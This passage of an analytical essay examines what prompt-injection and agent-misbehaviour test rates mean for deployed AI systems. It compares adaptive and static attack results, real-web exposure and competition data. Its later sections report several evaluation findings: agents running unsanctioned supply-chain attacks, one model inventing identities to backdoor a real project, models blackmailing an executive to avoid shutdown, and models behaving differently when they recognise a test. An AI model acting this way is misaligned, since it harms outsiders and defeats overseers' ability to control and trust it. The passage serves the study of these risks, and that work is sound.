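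These rates don't measure how often a company's own system would be hijacked. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, so they gave their attackers more computing power and feedback than many criminals would have. Some of the automated attacks on filters had access to the filter's confidence score. The researchers warn that the rates aren't necessarily comparable between defences, because they kept each defence's original test. They still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

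They are stricter about low rates, arguing that a test can't prove a defence is robust and can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A low rate is more reassuring if the testers tried hard to break the defence.

### What later tests found

*BrowseSafe++* (October 2026) reported a similar gap for current browser agents. The researchers tried one prewritten injection on each of 1,024 tasks and then let an attacker revise it, for up to 64 attempts in total. The table shows five of the seven agents.

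| Agent's model | Original injection | Within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

Judged by the original injections, Kimi K2 looked safer than Sonnet 5. After adaptation, it was by far the more vulnerable of the two.

The second column combines the effects of more attempts and better attacks, but a calculation can partly separate them. For a given average success rate, repetition breaks the most tasks when every task is equally vulnerable. Repeating the original injection 64 times against Kimi K2 would therefore break at most about 32% of tasks, so most of the rise to 95% must come from revising the attacks. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives a maximum of 73%, well above the observed 31%, so repetition alone could explain that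 rise.

The success rate also depended on the attacker's goal. Adapted attacks against Sonnet 5 succeeded on 40.57% of tasks where the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer, but on 7.90% of tasks where the agent had to change something in an application. The lower figure is probably more relevant to a company whose agent can send money or delete files.

Some of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke have since failed in other researchers' tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that static attacks on a small open model had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The adaptive tests used only 40 cases, which the researchers had selected because they were vulnerable, so the 50% figure overstates how often the same attacks would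 succeed on the full benchmark.

A defence outside the model may hold up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. One defence instead used ordinary application code to check each response before the user received it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

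The 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 0.02% for that result, but the rule assumes independent attempts, and an adaptive attacker builds each attempt on the last. If the attacker was pursuing an approach that could not work, another thousand attempts would add little evidence that the check was secure. The check also had a narrower task than most defences because it only had to stop secrets from leaving. It could not, for example, stop an agent from deleting a file.

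Researchers have also proposed controls that restrict an agent's actions by fixed rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* describes a protocol for testing such controls against an attacker who knows the rules. When it appeared in June 2026, its authors considered it an open question whether attack success rates against these controls would stay near zero or the controls would fail as the earlier defences had.

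### Low single-message rates in Cisco's study

Cisco's May 2026 comparison of single messages and conversations also shows that a low success rate can be precise but cover too narrow a set of attacks. Cisco sent each of the 15 closed models 2,006 single messages, so GPT-5.4's low single-message rate has a margin of error of only about 0.7 percentage points, but its rate in conversations was nine times as high.

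Across the 15 models, attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations. Cisco counts the two reasoning settings of Grok 4.1 Fast as separate models, and the 88.30% rate is for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off.

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
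| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |

The ranking changed considerably in conversation. Nova 2 Lite moved from twelfth of the 15 models with single messages to first. Amazon's other two models also had much lower rates in conversation, but both were still more vulnerable than most of the 15.

If the conversations had opened with the same prompts as the single-message test and then continued, the extra messages could only have given the attacker more chances. These falls of 26 points or more must therefore come from different attacks, different requests or a different way of counting. Cisco's two columns differ in their collections of attacks as well as in persistence, so comparing them doesn't measure what persistence alone adds.

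The error margins for the conversation results are also too narrow to be relied on for ranking models with similar rates. Cisco calculated them as if its 6,986 attacks were independent, but each conversation contained almost five attacks on average. Opus 4.6's rate of 16.20% looks significantly higher than Opus 4.5's 11.16% if each model's roughly 466 attacks are counted separately. But if attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, each conversation is closer to a single observation, and chance could easily produce the gap.

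Cisco selected many of its prompts because they had high success rates, and it tested the models without the filters and system prompts of finished products. It therefore states that its results aren't estimates of how common such failures are in real use.

According to SC Media, Cisco concluded that, if no model is safe against persistent attackers, companies must rely on protections outside the model, such as monitoring and runtime guardrails. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the study didn't test it because no such protections were switched on. Amy Chang, one of the study's two authors, was more careful. She said in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that guardrails reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. The retests by Nasr and colleagues support her caution, since three of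 the four filters failed against more than 90% of attacks.

### Many attacks but few techniques

A test with thousands of attacks may be no more thorough than one with a hundred, because the thousands may be variations on a handful of ideas. Suppose the email assistant resists 1,000 malicious newsletters that each use one of five tricks, with different names, dates and wording. If those differences don't affect the result, the testers have made only five independent observations. Even if the five tricks were a random sample of all those attackers use, the upper bound on the share of tricks that succeed would be 45%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent observations would give.

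Automated attackers are prone to this kind of repetition. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards every success, so once a program finds a trick that works, training does little to push it toward others. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, studied how this affects developers who use such attacks to train their agents. They ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith found a working attack for 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 attacks in total. RL-Hammer found one for 33.39% and collected 4,282.

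The researchers then trained agents to resist each collection and tested them on 40 new tasks against three attacks the agents had not seen. They did this for two models and two training methods. The table shows how many tasks were hijacked by whichever of the three attacks worked best.

| Model and training method | Trained on PISmith's larger collection | Trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection |
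|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Llama 8B, imitation of correct examples | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct examples | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four tests, but this is only weak evidence that thousands of extra attacks usually make a defence worse. The Llama collections were almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks, so those two tests provide little evidence about the effect of size. The Qwen3-4B collections differed greatly in size, and the larger one produced the weaker defence in one test and the stronger defence in the other. Even the gap between 19 and 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two agents were equally vulnerable. The study is good evidence, however, that thousands of extra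 attacks don't guarantee a stronger defence.

He and colleagues also looked for the repetition directly. They had a language model identify the strategy behind each attack, built a catalogue of strategies from each collection, and had a model grade from 0 to 1 how well the catalogue explained a set of unseen attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stagnated or declined after the early rounds. Their own program, which earns an extra reward for finding a new strategy, reached about 0.60. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out that the researchers haven't checked this grading against human judgement and don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the weaker defence.

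Static attacks almost never worked on agents trained on the more varied attacks, and adaptive attackers with about 250 attempts per task hijacked at most 4 of the 40 tasks. Most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* did much worse, but the developers of this defence tested it themselves, using a small model as the attacker. They acknowledge that an attacker with a larger budget might succeed more often.

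Other research suggests the same. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a study in which adding training attacks that clustered on two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. It also notes that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, converged on a narrow class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single defender.

*AutoPI* found that even a general adaptive attacker can overlook a weakness. Within 150 attempts, one such attacker broke 40% of the paper's scenarios for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 64% when restricted to a single technique. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique too, but it spent its attempts on others. The paper therefore recommends publishing the share of techniques covered next to the success rate, because an average doesn't reflect a weakness to a technique that nobody tried.

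Gray Swan's static benchmark has some protection against repetition because its creators removed duplicates before choosing the 1,130 attacks. Anthropic doesn't explain what counted as a duplicate, and removing only near-identical texts would still leave attacks that express the same idea in different words. The creators also kept attacks that worked on several models, which makes the test harder but may leave out weaknesses found in only one model.

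### When developers retire a benchmark

Anthropic writes that its Claude models have saturated most public prompt injection benchmarks, so the scores no longer distinguish one model from another. Its models had been at or near the best possible score on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark for several releases, and with Sonnet 5 Anthropic replaced it with Gray Swan's set of 1,130 attacks.

The limit is partly statistical. A tester would need about 23,500 independent attempts on each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1%. Few fixed collections of attacks are close to that size, and repeating the same attacks wouldn't add independent attempts.

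Models can saturate public tests and still be insecure. Opus 4.8 belongs to the generation that had saturated most public tests, yet Gray Swan's adaptive tool Shade succeeded against it in 23 of 40 coding scenarios with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards.

A saturated benchmark is still useful for detecting regressions. If a new model is vulnerable to attacks that its predecessors resisted, something has gone wrong in training, and a developer that has deleted the test won't notice. Anthropic no longer reports the retired benchmark, so outsiders can't use its system cards to check for this.

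The replacement still clearly separates some developers' models. Attackers were expected to succeed within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 43.9% of the time against Luna, another of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. It may already be close to saturation for the strongest models, since Opus 5's 2.0% could come from as few as two working attacks.

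## When can a test result be read as a rate for deployed systems?

In Anthropic's browser test, 3.70% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards. A company that reads this result may want to know how many of its own browsing sessions attackers would take over in a year, which is a population rate. The table compares what such a rate requires with what the test provides.

| Requirement | Population rate for the email assistant | Anthropic's browser test |
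|---|---|---|
| Population | Every account that used the assistant | 129 scenarios that Anthropic built |
| Unit of use | One account for one month | One attempt at an attack |
| Period | March | None |
| Sample | All accounts, or a random selection | Scenarios in which the agent always meets the attack |
| Detection | A search of the logs, which may miss cases | A program that checks the test environment |

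The laboratory test lacks the first four. It does better on the fifth than a deployment could, because the testers know where they put the attack and what a success would look like.

Sampling and detection are both hard when compromises are rare. Suppose again that attackers compromised 4 of 20,000 accounts in March. A random sample of 1,000 accounts would miss all 4 about 81% of the time. A monitor that wrongly flags one account in 1,000 would raise about 20 false alarms alongside the 4 real cases, so someone would have to investigate every alarm before publishing a rate.

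### From attempts to sessions

Without such data, a company can still break the rate it wants into three factors and ask what it knows about each:

compromise per session = chance of meeting an attack × chance that the system reads it × chance that the attack succeeds once read.

The email assistant meets an attack when a malicious newsletter arrives in the mailbox. It reads the attack if the user asks for a summary of that newsletter and the software passes the hidden text to the model. The attack succeeds if the assistant then sends the unauthorised message. In Anthropic's browser test, the agent always viewed the attack, so the first two factors were 1 and the 3.70% measures only the last one.

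If 1 session in 10,000 contains an attack (an invented figure) and the agent always reads it, the rate is 1/10,000 × 1 × 3.70%, or 3.7 compromises per million sessions. A company with a million sessions a month would expect about 44 compromises a year. With an exposure of 1 in 100, the rate would be 370 per million, and with 1 in a million it would be 0.037 per million. Anthropic's test does not show which exposure is realistic, and that uncertainty is far larger than any error in the 3.70%.

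The company would also need the success rate for the configuration it uses. With auto mode on, no attempt succeeded, and the upper bound on the attempt-level rate was between 0.23% and 2.3%. At the same invented exposure, the upper bound is between 0.23 and 2.3 compromises per million sessions.

Multiplying averages can give the wrong rate even if each average is correct. In a hypothetical company, 90% of sessions are routine, with an exposure of 1 in 100,000 and a success rate of 1%. The other 10% involve strangers' documents, with an exposure of 1 in 1,000 and a success rate of 20%. The average exposure is about 1 in 9,200 and the average success rate is 2.9%, which multiply to 3.2 compromises per million sessions. The true rate is 20 per million, because the sessions that meet most of the attacks are also the easiest to hijack. The calculation needs the success rate in sessions that meet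 an attack, and a test whose scenarios represent ordinary use wouldn't measure that rate.

### How often agents meet an attack

Some researchers have begun to measure exposure on the public web. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections across 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They checked the matches, partly by hand, because many pages only discuss prompt injections. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real instructions to AI systems, found on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. An agent would have to open about 12 random pages per session to reach the invented exposure of 1 in 10,000.

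Few of these instructions would worry a company that uses a browser agent. Site operators had placed 81% of them on their own sites, often to interfere with programs that copy web content. Khodayari and colleagues also collected instructions from two other sources, bringing the total to 15,387. More than half were requests for useless output, such as random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors (one instruction could have several purposes). Only 13, on ten pages, were meant to obtain secrets or a system prompt. Even if all ten pages came from Common Crawl, the rate would be one page in 120 million.

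The study is also relevant to the second factor. About 70% of the instructions were in places that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the page's code or the headers that a server sends before the page. An agent that works from screenshots wouldn't see those instructions, but one that receives the raw page might.

Khodayari and colleagues estimated the third factor by having 13 models summarise pages containing such instructions, in 5,200 trials. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

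These measured figures can replace the invented factor in a rough calculation. An agent that opens 12 random pages per session and receives them with their structure intact would obey an injected instruction in about 0.2 to 1.1 sessions per million. Nearly all of those instructions would be pranks or defences against copying. For attempted data theft, the same calculation gives at most about one session per billion, if these attempts succeed no more often than the others.

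No company should treat that figure as its own risk, because agents don't visit random pages and attackers can put their instructions where agents are likely to go. A search for known phrases also misses attacks with unusual wording, which may include the most carefully made ones. The archive doesn't cover private email, where an attacker can choose the recipient. The email assistant's exposure could be thousands of times higher than a browser agent's, or it could be lower, and a web crawl can't show which.

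Google also searched Common Crawl in 2026, using phrase matching, a Gemini model to classify the matches, and human review. It found mostly pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. The few attempts at data theft or destruction were unsophisticated, and many looked like individual experiments. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects them to grow in number and sophistication. But it published only the relative increase, so readers can't tell whether cases rose from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

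Security companies have found more serious attempts. In *Fooling AI Agents*, Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement containing hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve it. The team also saw attempts to trigger payments, delete data and leak sensitive information, and it concludes that attackers are now using the technique. It grades these attacks by what the attacker wanted, because defenders can seldom see which ones worked. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which an attack like the scam advertisement had fooled a deployed ad-checking agent.

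Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March, scripts tried to manipulate the company's own detection systems. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* says researchers at the security firm Forcepoint searched for malicious pages and found working examples. Such searches show that people are planting attacks. They can't give an exposure rate, because the researchers look where they expect to find attacks and don't count the harmless pages an ordinary agent would have visited.

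Bug bounties have a similar limit. Google pays outside researchers to report AI vulnerabilities, but its account of the web search gives no results from that programme. Even a count of valid reports wouldn't supply the missing factor. Fifty reports in a year could result from a weak product or a generous reward, and they would come from people trying to break the system rather than from customers whom attackers had compromised.

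### What the 2026 competition measured

Much more data exists on the third factor. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Gray Swan competition that CAISI helped to analyse. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

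The 3.2% success rate depends heavily on how participants divided their attempts among the models, so it can't be read as the share of real attacks that succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 7% of the attempts and accounted for about 19% of the successes. Without that model, the overall rate would be 2.8%. If participants had made all their attempts on Opus 4.5, the rate would presumably have been close to 0.5%.

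The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. The 12.8% success rate covers only the 67,634 attacks they submitted. The organisers also removed exact duplicates for each model and scenario, whereas a criminal with a working attack would probably send it repeatedly.

The competition had no equivalent of the first two factors. Each attack went into content the agent was about to process. The attackers could read the whole conversation up to that point, knew which harmful action they had to trigger, and competed for $40,000 in prizes. The organisers had asked for the vendors' extra filters to be switched off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks "rather than real-world attack frequencies".

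Their confidence intervals cover only chance variation within the contest, so they don't remove these limits. In scenarios where agents used tools such as email or shopping software, 4.82% of attempts succeeded, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is narrow because there were so many attempts. In coding scenarios, the rate was 2.51%. The researchers suspect it was lower because they built those scenarios from real coding sessions, which may resemble the data used in the models' safety training. If they are right, making a scenario more realistic can change the result by far more than the width of the interval.

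The published rates are lower than the rates at which agents performed the harmful action, because an attack usually counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also concealed the action. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the concealment check in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5%. Opus 4.5's reply passed the check in 23.7% of the cases where it performed the action, so it must have performed the action in about 2% of attempts, four times its published rate.

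A company that counts only the incidents its users report would miss many hijackings. Across the models with published figures, between about a quarter and a half of the hijacked agents gave the user no hint in their replies. Some users might look through the record of the agent's actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider those records too long and complex for people to check effectively.

In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a post about the results, Dziemian (2026) argues that even a 0.5% attack success rate is serious because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. The argument leaves out how many of those inputs are attacks. An agent that reads 5,000 inputs a day (an invented figure) would be hijacked 25 times a day if every input were an attack from the competition. If 1 input in 10,000 were such an attack (also invented), it would be hijacked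 about once every 400 days. A provider running 1,000 of these agents would still see two or three hijackings a day, so Dziemian's concern about scale can be justified, but not by the 0.5% rate alone.

### Targeted attackers and shared attacks

The per-session calculation describes the risk to an average user who occasionally comes across an attack, and is of little use for someone an attacker has targeted. If a thief wants one company's invoices and knows that its staff use an email assistant, the exposure is close to 1, and the thief can keep trying.

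The scenario-level rate is a better starting point for this case. In the browser test without safeguards, at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 8.5% of the scenarios. The same test is compatible with both 3.7 compromises per million ordinary sessions, at the invented exposure, and about a one in twelve chance that a skilled attacker with ten tries hijacks a chosen target. The chance is higher if the attacker is willing to hijack any employee's agent. If 20 employees use the agent for unrelated kinds of work, and each kind has an independent 8.5% chance of being vulnerable, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 83%.

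The software developer Simon Willison has this kind of attacker in mind when he calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks effectively worthless. After 100 independent tries, an attacker would have a 63% chance of getting something past it. But the same filter would cut compromises from attacks that users meet by accident from 3.7 to 0.037 per million sessions. The filter's value therefore depends on whether a company is worried about an attacker who keeps trying or about attacks that users meet by accident.

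When many sessions meet the same attack, the average rate of compromise doesn't change, but compromises arrive together. Suppose that 1,000 of a month's 10 million sessions meet an attack, and that attacks succeed 3.70% of the time. If all 1,000 attacks are different and succeed independently, there will usually be between 25 and 49 compromises. Now suppose that all 1,000 sessions meet the same text, on one popular page, and that any given text works either every time or never. No sessions are compromised in 96.3% of months, and all 1,000 are compromised in the other 3.7%. The average is 37 a month in both cases. With one new text each month, a company would have a 64% chance of going a whole year without a compromise, and it might wrongly conclude that its agents were secure.

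Real attacks fall between these extremes, but evidence suggests substantial correlation. After the competition, the organisers reran successful attacks on the models they had originally broken. At least half worked again against the Claude and GPT models, although only 0.5% to 1.3% of all attempts against the three Claude models had succeeded during the competition. An attack that has already worked would therefore, if placed on a popular page, hijack a far larger share of the agents that read it than the average success rate.

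The same attack text can also work on different products. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against 9 models. Of the attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. If a company uses several developers' models to spread its risk, one attack may still work on all of them.

People who plant instructions on web pages already reuse templates. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions they collected, and the most common one appeared 3,504 times. Most of these templates are crude, and current models nearly always ignore them. If someone replaced a widely copied template with one that works, the rate of compromise could jump within days, even though the models and their test results had not changed.

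### Do tests overstate or understate the risk?

Anthropic describes its tests as deliberately favourable to the attacker, and Dziemian and colleagues say the same of their contest. A real attacker would first have to find out which tools an agent has and what its user is working on. Detection can also severely limit the number of tries. If a monitor catches 20% of failed attempts and the company then blocks the sender, the attacker loses access after about five failures on average.

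CAISI emphasises the opposite danger, that a test will fall behind real adversaries if it doesn't keep changing, because they keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular targets and defences. The strongest evidence for this comes from the retests by Nasr and colleagues, in which adaptive attackers broke defences whose published attack success rates were near zero.

The two positions are compatible because they mostly concern different factors. Reading 3.70% as the share of all sessions that attackers compromise ignores exposure and nearly always overstates that share. If the agent reads an attack in only 1 in 10,000 sessions, the overstatement is ten-thousandfold. As an estimate of the success rate once the agent has read an attack, a test rate can be too high or too low. Knowledge of the scenario and missing safeguards raise it, while a short test, a strict definition of success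 or unimaginative attackers lower it.

For the same reason, the competition's rates are not a strict upper bound, even for attacks in a single turn. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants discovered attacks that worked in many scenarios. If the contest had ended before those discoveries, both models' rates would have been lower. The contest also excluded attacks that unfold over several turns, for which Cisco found much higher success rates against most of the models it tested.

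A test rate is most likely to exaggerate the danger to an ordinary user who encounters mass-produced attacks on the web. It is most likely to understate the danger to an organisation that skilled attackers want to break into, especially if the organisation's agent can move money or read confidential files.

### The argument that no score is a security meter

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a donor-funded research group, rejects using any score to measure security. Its *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that a benchmark can't capture security because security is a property of a whole system and emerges from how its parts work together. Publishing a benchmark also contaminates it, since developers can then train on it, and benchmarks tend to measure narrow performance.

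Much of the argument rests on the history of ordinary software. In the late 1990s, companies hired people to break into their programs and treated the result as a measure of security. In the paper's press release (BIML, 2026), co-author Gary McGraw calls such a test a "badness-ometer that tops out at 'who knows?'". A successful break-in shows that the program is insecure, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it is secure. The software industry later added reviews of code and design, and eventually standards for how companies should develop software. BIML expects AI security to follow a similar path.

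McGraw's description also fits tests of AI systems. One reproducible success establishes a weakness, but even the 0 of 129 result for Opus 5 doesn't establish security.

BIML's other main evidence is less direct. It cites UC Berkeley research that found eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be exploited to get nearly perfect scores without completing any task. That is a good reason to distrust high scores on such benchmarks, but it doesn't establish that any developer has gamed a prompt injection test. Prompt injection tests have a comparable loophole, because an agent that refuses to do anything would have an attack success rate of 0%. The rate therefore means little unless the testers also report how often the agent completes its ordinary work.

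Even a perfectly measured population rate would reflect only the compromises that attackers achieved against the systems of one period, not how vulnerable those systems were. In the example of the shared text, the measured rate would be zero in most months, though the agents would be just as vulnerable then as in the month when attackers compromised 1,000 sessions. A population rate is useful for estimating past losses and perhaps for setting insurance premiums, but it predicts future compromises only as long as attackers don't change what they do.

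BIML accepts benchmarks for comparing models on specific tasks, as long as nobody treats the scores as security ratings. This is too generous, because comparisons fail when the tests use different attackers, judges or numbers of tries. It is also too strict, because a company that has measured its own exposure needs an estimate of how often attacks succeed once its agent reads them, and a careful test of its own configuration can supply a rough one. Bruce Schneier's *On AI Security* (2026) called BIML's paper a good report in May. He later said that developers are getting much better at blocking prompt injection in specific cases, which doesn't contradict that assessment, because such tests can measure progress on specific cases.

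*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry benchmarking consortium MLCommons, presents a jailbreak benchmark as a solution to the problem of quantifying AI security. The benchmark measures how often a system responds acceptably to ordinary test prompts, then applies widely known jailbreaks and measures again with the same judges. The difference, called the resilience gap, has to be reported with both rates, because a fall from 95% to 75% acceptable responses and a fall from 60% to 40% both give a gap of 20 percentage points. The accompanying white paper is more modest and describes the benchmark as a tool for monitoring and improvement, not a final score. On that reading, MLCommons disagrees with BIML mainly about how useful such a tool is.

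The weakest part of BIML's case is its alternative. BIML recommends controlling where training data comes from, researching what happens inside models, and investing in good development processes, starting by identifying which activities reliably reduce risk. That first step is sensible, but it means that nobody yet knows which activities do. To find out, researchers would need population rates, so that they could compare how often attackers compromise deployments that use a given process with how often they compromise similar deployments that don't.

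## What do results from simulated environments say about real ones?

Some security tests have no attacker. The testers give an agent a task in a staged setting and record whether it does something harmful that nobody asked for. They might ask the email assistant to free up space in a mailbox and see whether it deletes a colleague's folder. The result is again a share of runs, but it measures the agent's own behavior.

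The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a prominent result of this kind on 28 September 2026. Before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was released, AISI tested it for unrequested supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. All the targets were simulated. In the summary on its *Blog*, AISI reports only that Astra does this in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

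### What the 29.2% measures

Astra was working on a security test that limited what it could attack, with no internet connection and without the cyber classifiers that normally block this kind of activity. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that AISI first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. The 29.2% is therefore the rate for a model that had been told other approaches had failed. If only 1 job in 100 (an invented figure) reached such a dead end and the model never attacked outsiders otherwise, the rate over all jobs would be about 0.3%.

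A run counted towards the 29.2% only if Astra completed the attack, so the figure reflects both willingness and ability. A model that tried and failed would score zero, which may partly explain GPT-5.5's zero.

The way the simulation was set up also affected the rate. Astra often asked for permission before an attack and got an automatic reply leaving the decision to the model, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor who answered "no" would presumably have prevented some of the attacks. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. When AISI used stricter instructions that limited the scope to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so vague instructions can't be the whole explanation. However, Help Net Security gives no rate for the stricter version.

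It also does not give the number of runs. If each model had the same number, the smallest that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 completed attacks for Astra and 3 for Sol. With 48 runs each, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol. Chance would be unlikely to explain the gap between Astra and Sol, but it could easily explain the gap between Sol and GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5's zero completed attacks in 48 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 6%.

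Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI judges it "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation. It names simulation awareness as the main limitation, meaning that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs that the environment was fake.

OpenAI's own simulation, which replayed internal coding tasks, ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks, or about one per 1,600 tasks for Astra and one per 740 for Sol.

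Both results can be correct. Most coding tasks can be finished honestly, so a model rarely has a reason to break the rules, while AISI tested what a model does when a task seems impossible to finish honestly. Astra may behave better than Sol in routine work but worse when it is stuck. Even in OpenAI's simulation, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. A company that uses Astra for routine coding should probably give more weight to OpenAI's result, although OpenAI was testing its own product and acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show.

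### Counting actions, runs or models

In July, AISI had run a partly simulated test. The agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated company network, known as a cyber range, but AISI deliberately gave them live internet access so they could download tools. The developers' cyber classifiers were off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

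Seven models took part, in 122 runs. The same events give very different figures depending on the unit.

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions | 19 |
| Runs with at least one such action | 10 of 122 (8.2%) |
| Mythos 5 runs | 9 of 43 (20.9%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol runs | 1 of 35 (2.9%) |
| Runs of the other five models | 0 of 44 |
| Models with at least one such run | 2 of 7 (28.6%) |

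AISI says that the actions mostly came from a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, although "nineteen attacks" suggests 19 separate decisions to attack someone. Nor does "two of seven models" establish how common the behaviour is among models, although it makes it sound common. The other five models had only about nine runs each, and a model with no incident in nine runs could still have a true rate of 28%.

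The share of runs is the most informative of these figures, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. That one agent's decision may have added several runs to the count.

The gap between 9 of 43 and 1 of 35 would arise by chance only about one time in 50 if the runs had been independent and the two models equally likely to misbehave. But The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI doesn't present the split as a comparison and hasn't established that the models ran under matching conditions. In some runs, an error in the task prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended scope. If Mythos 5 had more of those runs, the error could explain part of the gap.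 It can't explain all the rule-breaking, because some agents with the correct instructions also broke the rules.

Sol's 2.9% in July can't be compared with its 6.3% in September either. The July figure covers any unsanctioned action on the real internet, and the September figure covers only completed attacks of one kind on simulated targets.

OpenAI notes that AISI's prompt listed the networks in scope but didn't tell the agents how they could use the internet. AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour, and says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts or outside testing. Its firmest claim is that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new". The July runs show that the behaviour can occur, and they are stronger evidence of this than the September simulation because the project and its maintainer were real.

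### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, just as drivers slow down when they see a police car. The test would then underestimate how often the model misbehaves.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in invented office scenarios. In the best-known scenario, a model handling a company's email learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. The 96% rate applies only to that scenario, and nobody knows how often a deployed model would face a comparable situation.

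In one variation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real before it acted. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was a test.

A difference that large makes the overall rate depend on how often the model recognises the test. If it did so in a share s of runs, the overall rate would be

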